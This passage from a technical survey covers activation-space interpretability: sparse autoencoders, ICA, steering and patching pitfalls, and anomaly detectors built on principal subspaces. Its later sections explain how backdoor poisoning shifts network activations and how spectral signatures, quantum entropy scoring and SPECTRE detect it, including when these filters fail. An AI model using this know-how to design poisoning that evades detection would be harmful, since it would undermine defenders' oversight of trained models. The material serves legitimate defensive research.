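| Method | Dead latents, out of 32,768 | Normalised squared error | Increase in the model's loss |
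|---|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 16,144 | 0.334 | 0.0084 |
| Auxiliary loss | 55 | 0.322 | 0.0080 |
| Active subspace initialization | 4 | 0.317 | 0.0078 |

Reviving nearly half the dictionary reduces the error by only about 5%. Having fewer dead latents also does not always mean lower error. At layer 7, active subspace initialization left 5,308 dead latents and the auxiliary loss left only 98, but the initialization gave the lower error (0.289 compared with 0.298).

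In a sparse autoencoder with about a million latents, standard training left 87% of them dead. Initialising the latents in the active subspace helped, but many still died. The share of dead latents fell below 1% only when Wang and colleagues also switched to SparseAdam, an optimiser that updates a parameter only when its gradient is non-zero. An ordinary optimiser keeps updating inactive latents using old gradients. Where activations have no clear low-rank structure, initialising in the active subspace makes little difference.

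### Is a low-rank part plus a sparse code the better model?

A low-rank model alone does much worse than an SAE. Delisle and Tan compared the two with 64 coefficients per token, and also gave PCA the exact value of PC1. In Llama-3.1-8B, the next 64 principal components left 69% of the content variance unexplained. Choosing the best 64 components separately for each token reduced this to 59%, while the standard SAE left 25%. The SAE had 16,384 directions to choose from and PCA at most 4,096, but the gap in unexplained variance is too large to conclude that a few shared directions describe the content.

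A sparse code alone is inefficient for directions that almost every token uses. These fit better in the linear path, which stores one number per direction on every token, whereas the dictionary stores numbers only for the directions a token uses. The linear path also helps with a direction like PC1, which few tokens may use strongly but which is so large that it distorts training. The dictionary is more efficient for all other directions.

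Activations contain all of these, so the combination is a better model than either part alone. But the evidence favours a small low-rank part, and the benefit varies widely. Outside Qwen, the bypass reduced content error by only 0.8–4.9%, and 11–28% of the content variance remained unexplained in all the models tested. Deng and colleagues' results for a 24-dimensional path are stronger but come from one layer of one model. If their matched sparsity counts only active latents, the combined model also uses 24 extra numbers per token.

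Rescaling the activations can achieve some of the same gains without a separate path. PCA whitening divides each principal component by its standard deviation, so that PC1 no longer dominates the training objective. With 64 numbers per token in Qwen-2.5-7B, whitening cut the content error by 39.4%, slightly more than the 37.6% from the bypass. But it raised the total error to 2.4 times the standard value, because the SAE reconstructed PC1 less accurately.

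The combined model differs slightly from the proposal M = L + S + noise, because the linear path absorbs massive activations into L, and the dictionary's part has a sparse code but is not itself sparse.

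## Can single directions and small subspaces be read as meaning?

The data can determine a small subspace almost exactly and still be compatible with any choice of axes inside it. Reading one axis as a concept therefore requires a further assumption about how concepts appear in activations.

### Many sets of axes for one subspace

A low-rank matrix L factors as AB, where the rows of B are r directions and each row of A holds one token's scores on them. For any invertible r-by-r matrix R,

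L = AB = (AR)(R⁻¹B)

so the scores AR on the directions R⁻¹B reproduce L just as well. For example, a token at (3, 1) has scores of 3 and 1 on the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). On the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), its scores are 2.6 and −1.8. If the first pair stood for "formal" and "French", each of the second pair would be a blend of the two, and the quality of the fit would not reveal this. The local directions in a mixture of factor analyzers have the same ambiguity.

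PCA, independent component analysis (ICA) and semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation (SNMF) each fix the axes with a different assumption.

| Method | What fixes the axes | When they stay ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | Perpendicular axes, ordered by variance | Several directions have nearly equal variance |
| ICA | Independent, non-Gaussian scores | Two or more underlying scores are Gaussian |
| SNMF | No negative scores, and few neurons per direction | Most tokens use all the directions at once |

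PCA's axes can be very unstable when variances are nearly equal. Suppose two independent quantities have variances of 1.02 and 1. In a sample of 1,000 tokens, they typically have a chance correlation of about 0.03, which is enough to turn PC1 by 36 degrees. If the variances were 4 and 1, the same correlation would turn it by only about one degree. Even a stable axis may not be meaningful, because PCA uses only the covariance of the data. In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) illustrate this with three datasets that have identical principal components: a single Gaussian cloud, a mixture of several Gaussians, and the outline of a dinosaur.

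ICA first whitens the data, rescaling it so that every direction has a variance of 1. This removes the differences in variance that PCA relies on. ICA then rotates the axes until the scores along them are as far from Gaussian as possible. This works because a mixture of independent quantities is closer to Gaussian than the quantities themselves. Excess kurtosis is one measure of how far a distribution is from Gaussian. It is zero for a Gaussian and large when most values are ordinary and a few are extreme. A feature that is on for 1% of tokens and off for the rest has an excess kurtosis of 95, while an axis halfway between two such independent features has only 47.5. If both features were Gaussian, every axis would have an excess kurtosis of zero. Independence is also a strong assumption for language, where concepts such as "French" and "Paris" tend to occur together.

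SNMF requires every token's scores to be zero or positive. If some tokens have scores of (1, 0) and others (0, 1), rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives some of them a negative score, so the constraint rules out that rotation. But if all the scores lie between (2, 1) and (1, 2), small rotations keep them positive, so the constraint allows more than one set of axes.

### ICA on language models

Massive activations make ICA hard to run on a language model. Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, fitted it to a million activations at each layer of GPT-2 Small, and the standard algorithm converged at only 2 of 12 layers. Dividing each activation by its length before centring and whitening raised this to 8. They also accepted a layer once 95% of its components had converged, which brought the total to 10. Where the fit still failed, they halved the number of components. The rescaling discards the activations'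 lengths, so these components cannot describe what makes some activations massive.

They then labelled 50 random components from each of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B, using the texts on which each component was strongest. They were highly confident in 127 of the 150 labels. This is limited evidence that the components have meaning, because people find patterns easily. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues looked at the ten sentences that scored highest on a direction in BERT, an early language model. Two annotators both saw a pattern for 80% of individual neurons and 82% of random directions.

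Testing the labels on new prompts gives better evidence. A GPT-2 component labelled "after" scored −22.7 at that word in "The puppy ran after the ball" and 1.5 when "through" replaced it. A second expert wrote such matched prompts for all 127 confident labels and judged 121 of the labels supported and 6 partly supported. The most strongly non-Gaussian components also tended to need the least context to activate, so they may be easier to label simply because a single word or short phrase triggers them.

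A single component rarely captured the whole meaning of a word. Liu and Han found that each of four uses of "bank" in one paragraph was a mixture of components for finance, places, grammar and position in the text. The last use referred to a river bank, but its strongest components still included financial ones. It came shortly after "counters, accounts, and vaults", and the model did not yet have access to the later words that settle the meaning.

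ICA and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find partly the same directions. Most ICA components had a moderate cosine similarity to their nearest latent in a public SAE. In a sample of nine pairs, the cosines ranged from 0.08 to 0.75. In the three least similar pairs, the SAE latent was inactive on the token where the ICA component was strongest. ICA components tended to stay active over a span of related words, such as "bank", "deposit" and "cash", while SAE latents usually peaked on one token.

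The ICA components were about as useful as SAE latents for classifiers that could use only a few of them, and clearly more useful than principal components. Liu and Han also deleted the components most associated with a topic and checked whether this degraded a classifier for that topic more than classifiers for other topics. ICA did better than the SAEs when they deleted a small or moderate number of components, but the SAEs caught up as the number grew. ICA can return at most as many components as the representation has coordinates, so it cannot match the fine detail of a large SAE dictionary.

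### Groups of neurons in an MLP

The neurons inside an MLP are a more natural place to look for meaningful axes than the residual stream, because a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, collect the neurons' activations in a matrix A with one column per token, and factor it as

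A ≈ ZY, with no negative entries in Y

Each column of Z is a weighted group of neurons, and Y records how strongly each token activates each group. The fitting alternates between solving for Z with Y held fixed and multiplying the entries of Y by factors that keep them from becoming negative. It keeps only the largest few percent of weights in each column of Z and sets the rest to zero. Multiplying a column by the MLP's output matrix gives the direction that the group writes to the residual stream.

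To test whether these groups affect behaviour, Shafran and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B the prompt "I think that" and amplified one group at a time. They generated eight completions for each of seven strengths and both signs, and had a language model rate the text for fluency and presence of the intended concept. The groups beat SAE latents at every layer tested. They often matched or beat difference-in-means, a supervised method that subtracts the average activation on neutral sentences from the average on sentences about the concept.

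However, the comparison favours directions that promote particular words. In later layers, each direction was labelled using the tokens whose scores it raised most, so a direction could succeed just by making the model produce those tokens. The main experiment also used only 100 groups. The small SAEs were hard to train on the same data, and Shafran and colleagues expect better tuning to improve them.

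A concept can occupy several axes at once, as the weekdays do in GPT-2. The groups for the seven days shared a core of neurons, and amplifying this core raised the scores of all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying only the neurons specific to Wednesday raised "Wednesday" by 2.5 and lowered each of the other days by at least 2.7. When Shafran and colleagues factored the groups again with fewer columns, the days merged into broader groups such as the middle of the week. The number of columns therefore partly determines whether "Wednesday" gets its own axis. The starting values may also matter because the fit can end in different local minima, but Shafran and colleagues did not compare different starts.

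### Massive coordinates as controls

A simpler approach skips the factorisation and interprets the model's own coordinates, starting with the largest. Roh, Cho and Kim (2026) did this in *Embracing Anisotropy* with questions from 57 school and university subjects. For each subject, they averaged every coordinate over the tokens of a prompt, took the absolute value, averaged over 50 prompts and all layers, and kept the 100 largest coordinates.

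Several of these coordinates respond to recognisable words. In Gemma-2-2B, coordinate 2106 was high on "ATP", "NAD" and "phosphorylation" in a biology question, and coordinate 1046 was high on numbers and operators in mathematics. Coordinate 334 ranked first in both subjects. It was high, at around 140, on topic words such as "biology" and "Krebs", but it reached 2,048 on the start token, so its rank may be due more to a massive activation than to the topic.

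Setting the most damaging coordinate for each subject to zero lowered accuracy by an average of 14.6 percentage points in Gemma and 51.3 in Qwen3-8B. These figures are exaggerated because the worst of thousands of coordinates was picked using the same 50 questions that measured the drop. But zeroing the coordinate with the largest average magnitude, chosen on separate prompts, still lowered accuracy by 11.4 points. This damage does not show that the coordinate represents the subject. Delisle and Tan's experiments on PC1 showed that models depend on the nearly constant value of a massive activation whatever the text is about, and zeroing the coordinate removes that value along with any information about the subject.

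Steering is a better test of whether these coordinates can be used to control the model. Roh and colleagues computed the average difference between activations on questions Gemma answered correctly and on those it got wrong, then added it to either all coordinates or only the selected ones. Accuracy rose by 1.5 points with all coordinates and by 3.1 with the selected ones. Steering only the selected coordinates was better in 34 subjects, worse in 5 and tied in 18. The advantage is small, since each subject had 50 test questions and a single question changes accuracy by two points. It may also partly reflect the choice of settings, because both figures are for the best settings tried.

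Jha, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training*, find a different role for large coordinates. They selected the roughly 5% of coordinates in Qwen2.5-1.5B whose average was unusually far from zero. Removing these raised perplexity from 10 to over a million, while removing the same number of random coordinates raised it to 35. Yet the model's correct and incorrect solutions to problems occupied almost the same subspace within the selected coordinates, and differed more in the other 95%.

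This fits the view that the largest coordinates mostly keep the model working and carry little of the content of its reasoning. It does not quite contradict the steering result, because subspace overlap compares the directions that activations occupy, while steering uses how far they lie along those directions. Activations for correct and incorrect answers could occupy the same directions but lie at different positions along them.

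### Reading predictions through a low-rank map

A lens turns an activation from the middle of a model into a guess about the next token. The simplest lens applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix directly. A trained lens first passes the activation through a translator, a linear map that learns to make the guess match the model's final prediction. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, save parameters by restricting the translator to

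translator = I + (α/r) BA

where I is the identity, α is a fixed scale, A has r rows and B has r columns. A constant offset completes the map. With 768 coordinates and r = 64, as in their tests on GPT-2 Small, this takes about a sixth of the parameters of a full translator. The savings allowed them to train 482 lenses for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

The error is the KL divergence between the lens's prediction and the model's. At the final layer of GPT-2 Small, the error of a translator trained at rank 64 was within 7% of the full-rank translator's, a smaller gap than the variation between full-rank runs with different seeds. Averaged over all layers, the rank-64 error was about 10% higher than the full-rank error. The change learned by the full-rank translator was not itself low-rank. Cutting it down to the best 64 directions raised the final-layer error by 54%, and those directions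 held only 59% of the change's squared size.

A small example shows how both results can be true. Suppose activations always have the form (t, 0), and the full translator's learned change multiplies the first coordinate by 1 and the second by 3. The 3 has no effect because the second coordinate is always zero. The best rank-one approximation of this change keeps the 3 and drops the 1, so it gets every activation wrong. Training at rank one would keep the 1 and get every activation right. A translator only has to be correct on activations that occur, and only in ways that affect the predicted token.

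A good low-rank lens does not show that the full translator, the activations or the model's later layers are low-rank. Even the rank-64 translator is not a rank-64 map, because its identity term passes all 768 coordinates through. The lens also only has to predict the next token, so it can ignore information the activation carries for later positions.

A lens also shows where information can be read, which may not be where the model uses it. Across their case studies, Pettyjohn and colleagues found that the places where a behaviour was most visible were not always the places where intervening changed it most.

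### Tidy components without meaning

Interpretability researchers often find a component that separates two sets of prompts, such as true and false statements, and conclude that the model uses it to tell them apart. But with few prompts, such separation can easily occur by chance. In a space of 4,096 coordinates, some direction will perfectly separate almost any 100 prompts into any two groups, even groups assigned at random. Restricting the search to principal components reduces this problem but does not remove it. If ten prompts are split at random into two groups of five, a given component separates the groups perfectly with probability 2/252, or 0.8%. Ten prompts have nine components, so the chance that at least one separates the groups is as much as 7%.

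More prompts do not help if they are all of one kind. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked at the sentences that most activated one BERT neuron. In Quora questions, these were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia text they described dated events, and in novels they described people handling objects. Random directions behaved similarly. The researchers attribute this to each dataset occupying its own region of activation space, where similar sentences lie close together. The sentences at the far end of a region in any direction will then resemble one another, even if the direction has no meaning elsewhere.

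The same caution applies to components with a plausible meaning. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found that the first principal component of a model's activations in different roles ran from roles resembling its usual assistant character to mystical ones. The paper still recommends defining the axis as the difference between the default activation and the average role activation, because the first component might mean something else in another model. This ties the axis to a stated contrast instead of to whatever varies most. But *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that limits set on this axis in English did not transfer to other languages.

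Gradual change can produce very orderly components from pure noise. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, studied a point that takes a random step at each moment in a space with many more dimensions than steps. For a long walk, the k-th principal component holds a share of the variance equal to

6/(π²k²)

The first component therefore holds 61% of the variance, the second 15% and the third 7%. The scores on each component trace a cosine wave over time, and plotting two components against each other gives a smooth curve, a parabolic arc for the first two. None of this reflects structure in the steps. The work was on a network's weights during training, but activations could show the same pattern if they drift across a long text or between training checkpoints.

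Shuffling the rows can't test whether smooth drift produced the components, because PCA ignores row order. Simulated data that drifts at the same rate is a fairer comparison. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) made a related comparison for a network trained on nuclear physics. Smoothness alone produces components that each have their own frequency, with the slowest explaining the most variance. The network's components for proton number instead separated odd numbers from even ones, which smooth drift would not do.

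### From separation to use

To show that the model uses a component, one has to change it and observe the output. Steering is the easiest way, but a vector that changes the output as intended need not be the one the model uses. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the output scores with respect to the activation, and v₀ is a direction with Jv₀ = 0, then for small changes

J(v + v₀) = Jv

so v and v + v₀ have the same effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, use this argument to show that steering alone cannot identify a unique direction. It is strictest for one prompt, since a direction that has no effect on one prompt may have an effect on another.

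Their experiments are less convincing. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, they steered five traits with two vectors, the average difference between contrasting prompts and the first principal component. The two gave similar results, although the cosines between them ranged from −0.54 to 0.32. Vectors that point in largely opposite directions should push a trait in opposite ways, so if the text comes out the same, a likely reason is that neither vector had much effect.

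Activation patching is more informative because it uses values the model itself produces. The researcher runs the model on one input, replaces part of an activation with its value from another input, and checks whether the answer changes to match the other input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that patching a subspace can still mislead.

Suppose a model's activations on two inputs differ by 2 along direction u, which has no effect on the output, and are equal along direction w, which does affect it. The model uses neither direction to tell the inputs apart. Patching only the diagonal direction (u + w)/√2 nevertheless changes the output. The difference of 2 along u has a projection of √2 on the diagonal, so the patch adds 1 along both u and w, although switching between the inputs would not normally change the value along w. Makelov and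 colleagues call this a dormant pathway.

Patching the whole activation exposes the illusion, because it adds 2 to u and nothing to w, so the output stays the same. The diagonal patch moved w by 1, and patching the remaining direction, (u − w)/√2, would move it back by 1. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove more generally in *Whose Effect Is It?* that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction.

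Distributed alignment search (DAS), the supervised method that scored highest in most of the localisation tests on mixtures of factor analyzers, often finds directions that have a larger effect when patched than the whole activation does. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to find one direction for the sentiment of film reviews. Patching that direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as patching the whole activation. Elsewhere in the network, DAS found effects even where the whole activation had none they could detect. The usual training objective rewards a larger effect without limit. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the effect of switching the whole input, most of the excess disappeared.

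The strongest evidence that a model uses a component therefore comes from swapping that component between inputs. The swap should change the answer much more than swapping random directions of similar variance does, but no more than swapping the whole activation does. The result should also hold on prompts of a different kind from those used to define the component. Deleting the component is weaker evidence because it can push activations outside their normal range, as may have happened when Deng and colleagues removed their dense component. Even a swap that passes these checks can mislead, because it can combine a pathway the model uses with a dormant one and produce an effect of the right size by coincidence.

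## How does an anomaly detector use low-rank structure?

An anomaly detector requires only a measure of how much normal activations vary along a direction, regardless of what the direction means or whether the model uses it. It compares a new activation with reference activations from ordinary inputs, reduces the comparison to one number, and flags the input if that number passes a threshold.

### Three scores from the same components

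Let μ be the mean of the reference activations, v₁, v₂, … their principal components, and λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … the variances along those components. An activation x has position sₖ = (x − μ)·vₖ along component k.

The Mahalanobis distance measures each position in units of the normal spread along that component. With Σ as the covariance matrix of the reference activations, its square is

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) = s₁²/λ₁ + s₂²/λ₂ + …

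The distance to the principal subspace ignores the first r components and gives all the others equal weight:

R² = ‖x − μ‖² − (s₁² + … + sᵣ²)

The third score doesn't need reference data. It starts from a batch that may contain a group of anomalies, computes the batch's own mean x̄ and top component v, and gives each member the score

τ = ((x − x̄)·v)²

For example, suppose normal activations have variances of 100, 1 and 0.01 along three axes, or standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. The first two axes span the subspace, and the batch's top component lies along the first axis.

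| Activation | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Distance to the subspace | Squared projection on the top component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units along the first axis | 4 | 0 | 400 |
| 10 units along the second axis | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 unit along the third axis | 100 | 1 | 0 |

Normal activations have an average squared Mahalanobis distance of 3, or 1 per dimension, so a value of 4 is unremarkable and 100 is extreme. The activation on the third axis is by far the closest to the mean in Euclidean distance, but it is the only one off the subspace. The distance to the subspace therefore detects it but misses the equally unusual activation on the second axis. The projection onto the subspace picks out only the activation on the first axis, which is not unusual.

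All three scores are weighted sums of squared positions along a set of directions. Mahalanobis distance weights the weakest directions most, while the batch score uses only the strongest.

If the data form clusters, a detector that uses a single mean can miss anomalies between them. In the earlier example with two clusters centred at (5, 0) and (−5, 0), the point (0, 0) has a Mahalanobis distance of zero. In 2018, Lee and colleagues proposed a version for image classifiers that measures the distance to the nearest class mean, using the covariance within classes. This gives (0, 0) a squared distance of 50, compared with 2 for the four ordinary tokens.

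### Lone anomalies and coordinated groups

A lone unusual input tends to fall outside the normal subspace because the strong components describe patterns that normal inputs share and an unusual input may not. Weak directions also far outnumber strong ones. If 50 of 4,096 dimensions are strong, a random direction has on average only 1.2% of its squared length inside the strong subspace. However, anomalies are not random directions, and one that resembles normal inputs can stay inside the normal subspace.

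A single anomaly hardly changes the principal components of a batch. For example, adding one activation at 1 unit along the third axis to 999 normal ones raises the variance along that axis from 0.01 to about 0.011, so it is still the direction with the least variance.

A group of inputs that share a hidden trigger can add a large variance along a direction in which normal inputs vary little. A backdoor attack, for instance, adds training images with a small mark and a false label, so that the network learns to give that label to any image with the mark. The mark shifts all these images' activations in roughly the same direction. A shift of length R in a fraction p of the batch adds a variance of p(1 − p)R² along that direction. If 10% of the batch is offset by 40 units along the third axis, the added variance is 144, which makes the weakest direction for normal inputs the strongest in the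 batch.

### Spectral signatures

The batch score comes from Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, who used it to remove poisoned images from a training set:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. For each label, collect the activations of all its images at a late layer and subtract their mean.
3. Compute the top singular vector v, and score each image by its squared projection on v.
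4. Remove the highest-scoring images, up to 1.5 times the largest share of poisoned images expected.
5. Train a new network from scratch on the rest.

They also give a condition for when this works. Suppose a share ε of the images with one label is poisoned, and neither the clean nor the poisoned activations have a variance above σ² in any direction. Let Δ be the difference between the means of the two groups. The condition is

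‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

The top component then separates the groups, meaning that some threshold has less than a fraction ε of the clean images above it and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned images below it.

The argument starts from the earlier formula for the covariance of clustered data, here with two clusters:

Σ = (1 − ε)Σ_clean + εΣ_poisoned + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ

The variance along Δ is at least ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖², so the variance along the top component v is at least as large. The first two terms contribute at most σ² of it, and the last term can contribute the rest only if v points mostly along Δ. Under the condition above, (v·Δ)² is at least two thirds of ‖Δ‖², so the groups' centres are at least 2σ/√ε apart along v. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most a share ε of each group lies more than σ/√ε from its own centre. When ε is small, a threshold between the centres therefore separates nearly all the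 images.

Rarer poisoned images have to be farther away for the method to detect them. With σ = 1, the required distance is about 11 when 5% of the images are poisoned, 24 when 1% are, and 173 for a single poisoned image among 5,000. The method is therefore unsuitable for finding lone anomalies.

Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. In their main results at 5% poisoning, or 250 images, one round of removal left no poisoned images in four of eight attacks and 57 in the worst case. After retraining, the attacks worked on marked test images at most one percentage point more often than in a network trained on clean data. In the worst case, the original network gave the false label to 74% of marked test images, a lower rate than in the other attacks, which may be why the signature was also weaker.

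The singular values fit the theory well. Adding marked planes to the images labelled "bird" changed the top three from 1,194, 1,116 and 968 to 1,613, 1,207 and 1,130. The new second and third values are close to the old first and second, as expected if the marked planes added one strong direction and left the others almost unchanged.

The same method failed on raw pixels, so the network's processing amplifies the trigger. Activation lengths alone could not reliably separate clean images from poisoned ones either, because the two groups' lengths overlapped substantially. A drawback of the method is that it removes the same share of images from every class, including classes without any poisoned images.

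### Whitening and quantum entropy scoring

The separability condition depends on the largest variance in any direction, even if the trigger acts along a direction with much less variance. In the three-axis example, σ² is 100, so a group making up 5% of the data must be 110 units away to meet the condition, even along the third axis, where the normal spread is only 0.1.

Whitening the batch with the normal variances removes this problem. The condition then requires a distance of only 11 whitened units, or 1.1 original units along the third axis.

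*Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (Dong, Hopkins and Li, 2019) combines whitening with a score that can use several directions at once. The method is designed for outliers that look normal individually, with ordinary lengths and distances to their neighbours, but together shift the mean or the covariance. These outliers may form several groups, each with its own direction, and a score based only on the top component would miss all but the strongest group.

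Their score for an activation x in the whitened batch is

τ = (x − x̄)ᵀ U (x − x̄), where U = exp(αΣ/λ₁) / tr exp(αΣ/λ₁)

Here Σ is the covariance of the whitened batch, λ₁ is its largest variance and exp is the matrix exponential. The score is again a weighted sum of squared positions, with the weight of component k proportional to e^(αλₖ/λ₁). The name refers to quantum entropy, which is high when the weight is spread over many directions. U is the best compromise between high quantum entropy and putting weight on high-variance directions.

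If α is zero, all directions have equal weight and the score is proportional to the activation's squared distance from the mean. As α grows, the score approaches the squared projection on the top component. Dong and colleagues recommend α = 4. Suppose a whitened batch contains two groups of outliers, which give it variances of 10 and 8 along two directions, and its variance along each of the other two directions is 1. With α = 4, the weights are about 0.66, 0.30, 0.02 and 0.02, so members of both groups get high scores.

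Over a wide range of α, the method did better than either extreme on synthetic data, on word vectors from a Sherlock Holmes novel mixed with words from Wikipedia, and on images in which groups shared an altered pixel. On the synthetic data, its lead over the top-component score grew with the number of outlier directions. But none of these tests used a network's activations, and those on real data used a separate clean sample for whitening.

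A defender may not have a clean sample. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) uses robust methods to estimate the mean and covariance from the suspect activations, then whitens the activations and applies quantum entropy scoring. The paper reports that this completely removed the backdoor in every benchmark attack that had succeeded.

The filter needs a robust estimate of the normal data's covariance. Suppose 10% of a batch is offset by 1 unit along the third axis, which raises the variance there from 0.01 to 0.1. After whitening with the normal covariance, the variance along this axis is 10, by far the largest of any direction. But whitening with the batch's own covariance gives every direction a variance of exactly 1, so the top component is arbitrary. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) proves that a filter that whitens this way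 can fail to lower the share of poisoned data at all.

### Virtual-logit matching

For lone anomalies, the main alternatives to subspace scores are confidence scores, which use only a classifier's logits. One of the most common is the energy score, ln Σ e^(logit), which is high when at least one logit is large. But any part of the activation orthogonal to all the class weights has no effect on the logits, so confidence scores can't detect changes in it.

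Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, combined the two kinds of evidence in a method called virtual-logit matching. They treat "none of the known classes" as an additional class, whose logit is proportional to the distance to the principal subspace, R:

l₀ = αR, where α = (average largest logit) / (average R)

They compute both averages on training images, so that the virtual logit has the same typical size as the largest real one. The anomaly score is the probability that the softmax gives to the extra class:

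ViM = e^(l₀) / (e^(l₀) + Σ e^(lᵢ))

Ranking inputs by this probability is the same as ranking them by αR − ln Σ e^(lᵢ), the scaled distance minus the energy score. Either a large distance or low logits can therefore be enough to flag an image. Suppose α is 2 and a normal image has logits of 10, 2 and 1 and a distance of 5. Its virtual logit is 10 and its probability is about 0.5. The probability exceeds 0.99 if the distance rises to 8 with the same logits, or if the largest logit drops to 4 with the same distance.

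Wang and colleagues tested the method on classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using images from outside those classes as anomalies. The table gives AUROCs for BiT, a convolutional network.

| Score | OpenImage-O | Textures | iNaturalist | ImageNet-O | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Distance to the subspace | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
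| Mahalanobis distance | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| ViM | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.91 |

Images of textures lie far from the subspace, at an average distance of 8.2, and all the subspace scores detect them easily. The plants and animals in iNaturalist have an average distance of only 4.7, the smallest of the four sets, and distance alone detects them less well than energy does. The comparison on ImageNet-O is somewhat unfair to confidence scores, because its creators selected images that fool detectors. For a vision transformer (ViT) pretrained on a larger collection, the gap between energy and ViM nearly disappeared, with averages of 0.95 and 0.96.

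The "principal subspace" in these tests is large, with 1,000 of 2,048 dimensions in BiT and 512 of 768 in the transformer. The method works because activations on normal images vary little along some directions, which can be true even if the activations are not low-rank.

*NECO* (Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues, 2023) uses a related score, the length of the activation's projection onto the subspace divided by the activation's total length. An activation with 4 units inside the subspace and 3 outside scores 0.8. Doubling the activation doubles its distance to the subspace from 3 to 6 but leaves the score unchanged. Ben Ammar and colleagues chose this score because the activations of anomalous images became increasingly perpendicular to the class means as two networks trained on CIFAR-10.

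### When subspace scores beat confidence scores

Recent comparisons suggest that the answer depends on the network as well as the anomalies. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, ranked 22 anomaly scores on classifiers trained on four sets of small images. They sorted the anomalies into near, middle and far by how much they differed from the training images, as measured by a separate vision model.

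On convolutional networks trained from scratch, energy and the largest logit were the best scores for detecting near anomalies. For middle and far anomalies, scores based on the geometry of the classes and the boundaries between them matched or outperformed them. On fine-tuned vision transformers, distance to the subspace and reconstruction error from principal components were among the best scores for near, middle and far anomalies alike. For the separate task of detecting normal images that the classifier had mislabelled, confidence scores were best on both kinds of network.

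Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier relate this difference to neural collapse. Their measure of misalignment between class means and classifier weights was 0.03 to 0.13 for the convolutional networks and 0.85 to 1.27 for the transformers. The link is plausible because the logits of a strongly collapsed network already reflect most of the variation in its activations, while a less collapsed network has more variation that the logits don't reflect. But the evidence is correlational. A predictor based on such measures chose good scores for one convolutional network after training on another, but on 47 ImageNet models it did only about as well as a random shortlist of the same size.

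*CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) compares 17 scores on five networks. The table shows average AUROCs for six of the scores. "Rescaled" means that all activations were first scaled to the same length.

| Score | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ViT, ImageNet | Swin, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
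| Mahalanobis | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Mahalanobis, rescaled | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| ViM | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| CORE | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.91 |

Ordinary Mahalanobis distance does clearly worse than energy on three of the five networks, but the rescaled version does at least slightly better on all five. A subspace score may therefore do poorly because activations vary in length, rather than because the idea behind the score is wrong.

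CORE, the paper's own method, also adds a confidence score, energy, to a score based on information the logits miss. To compute the second score, it removes the activation's component along the predicted class's weight vector and measures the cosine similarity between the remainder and that class's average remainder. The cosine score alone beat energy by 2 to 4 percentage points on the three ImageNet networks but lost by 1 to 5 points on the two CIFAR-100 networks. The sum beat both scores on all five networks. This is evidence that information outside the logits is useful, but it doesn't show that normal activations occupy a small subspace, since the remainder has only one dimension fewer than the full activation.

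### Why nearest-neighbour scores miss small changes

A nearest-neighbour detector scores an activation by its distance to the k-th closest reference activation. It makes no assumption about the shape of the data, but it treats a unit of distance the same in every direction. Suppose an activation's neighbour is 10 units away within the normal subspace. Moving the activation 1 unit along an axis perpendicular to that subspace, where the normal spread is 0.1, increases the distance from 10 to √101, or about 10.05. The move is ten times the normal spread in that direction, but the increase in distance is too small to distinguish from ordinary variation in neighbour distances.

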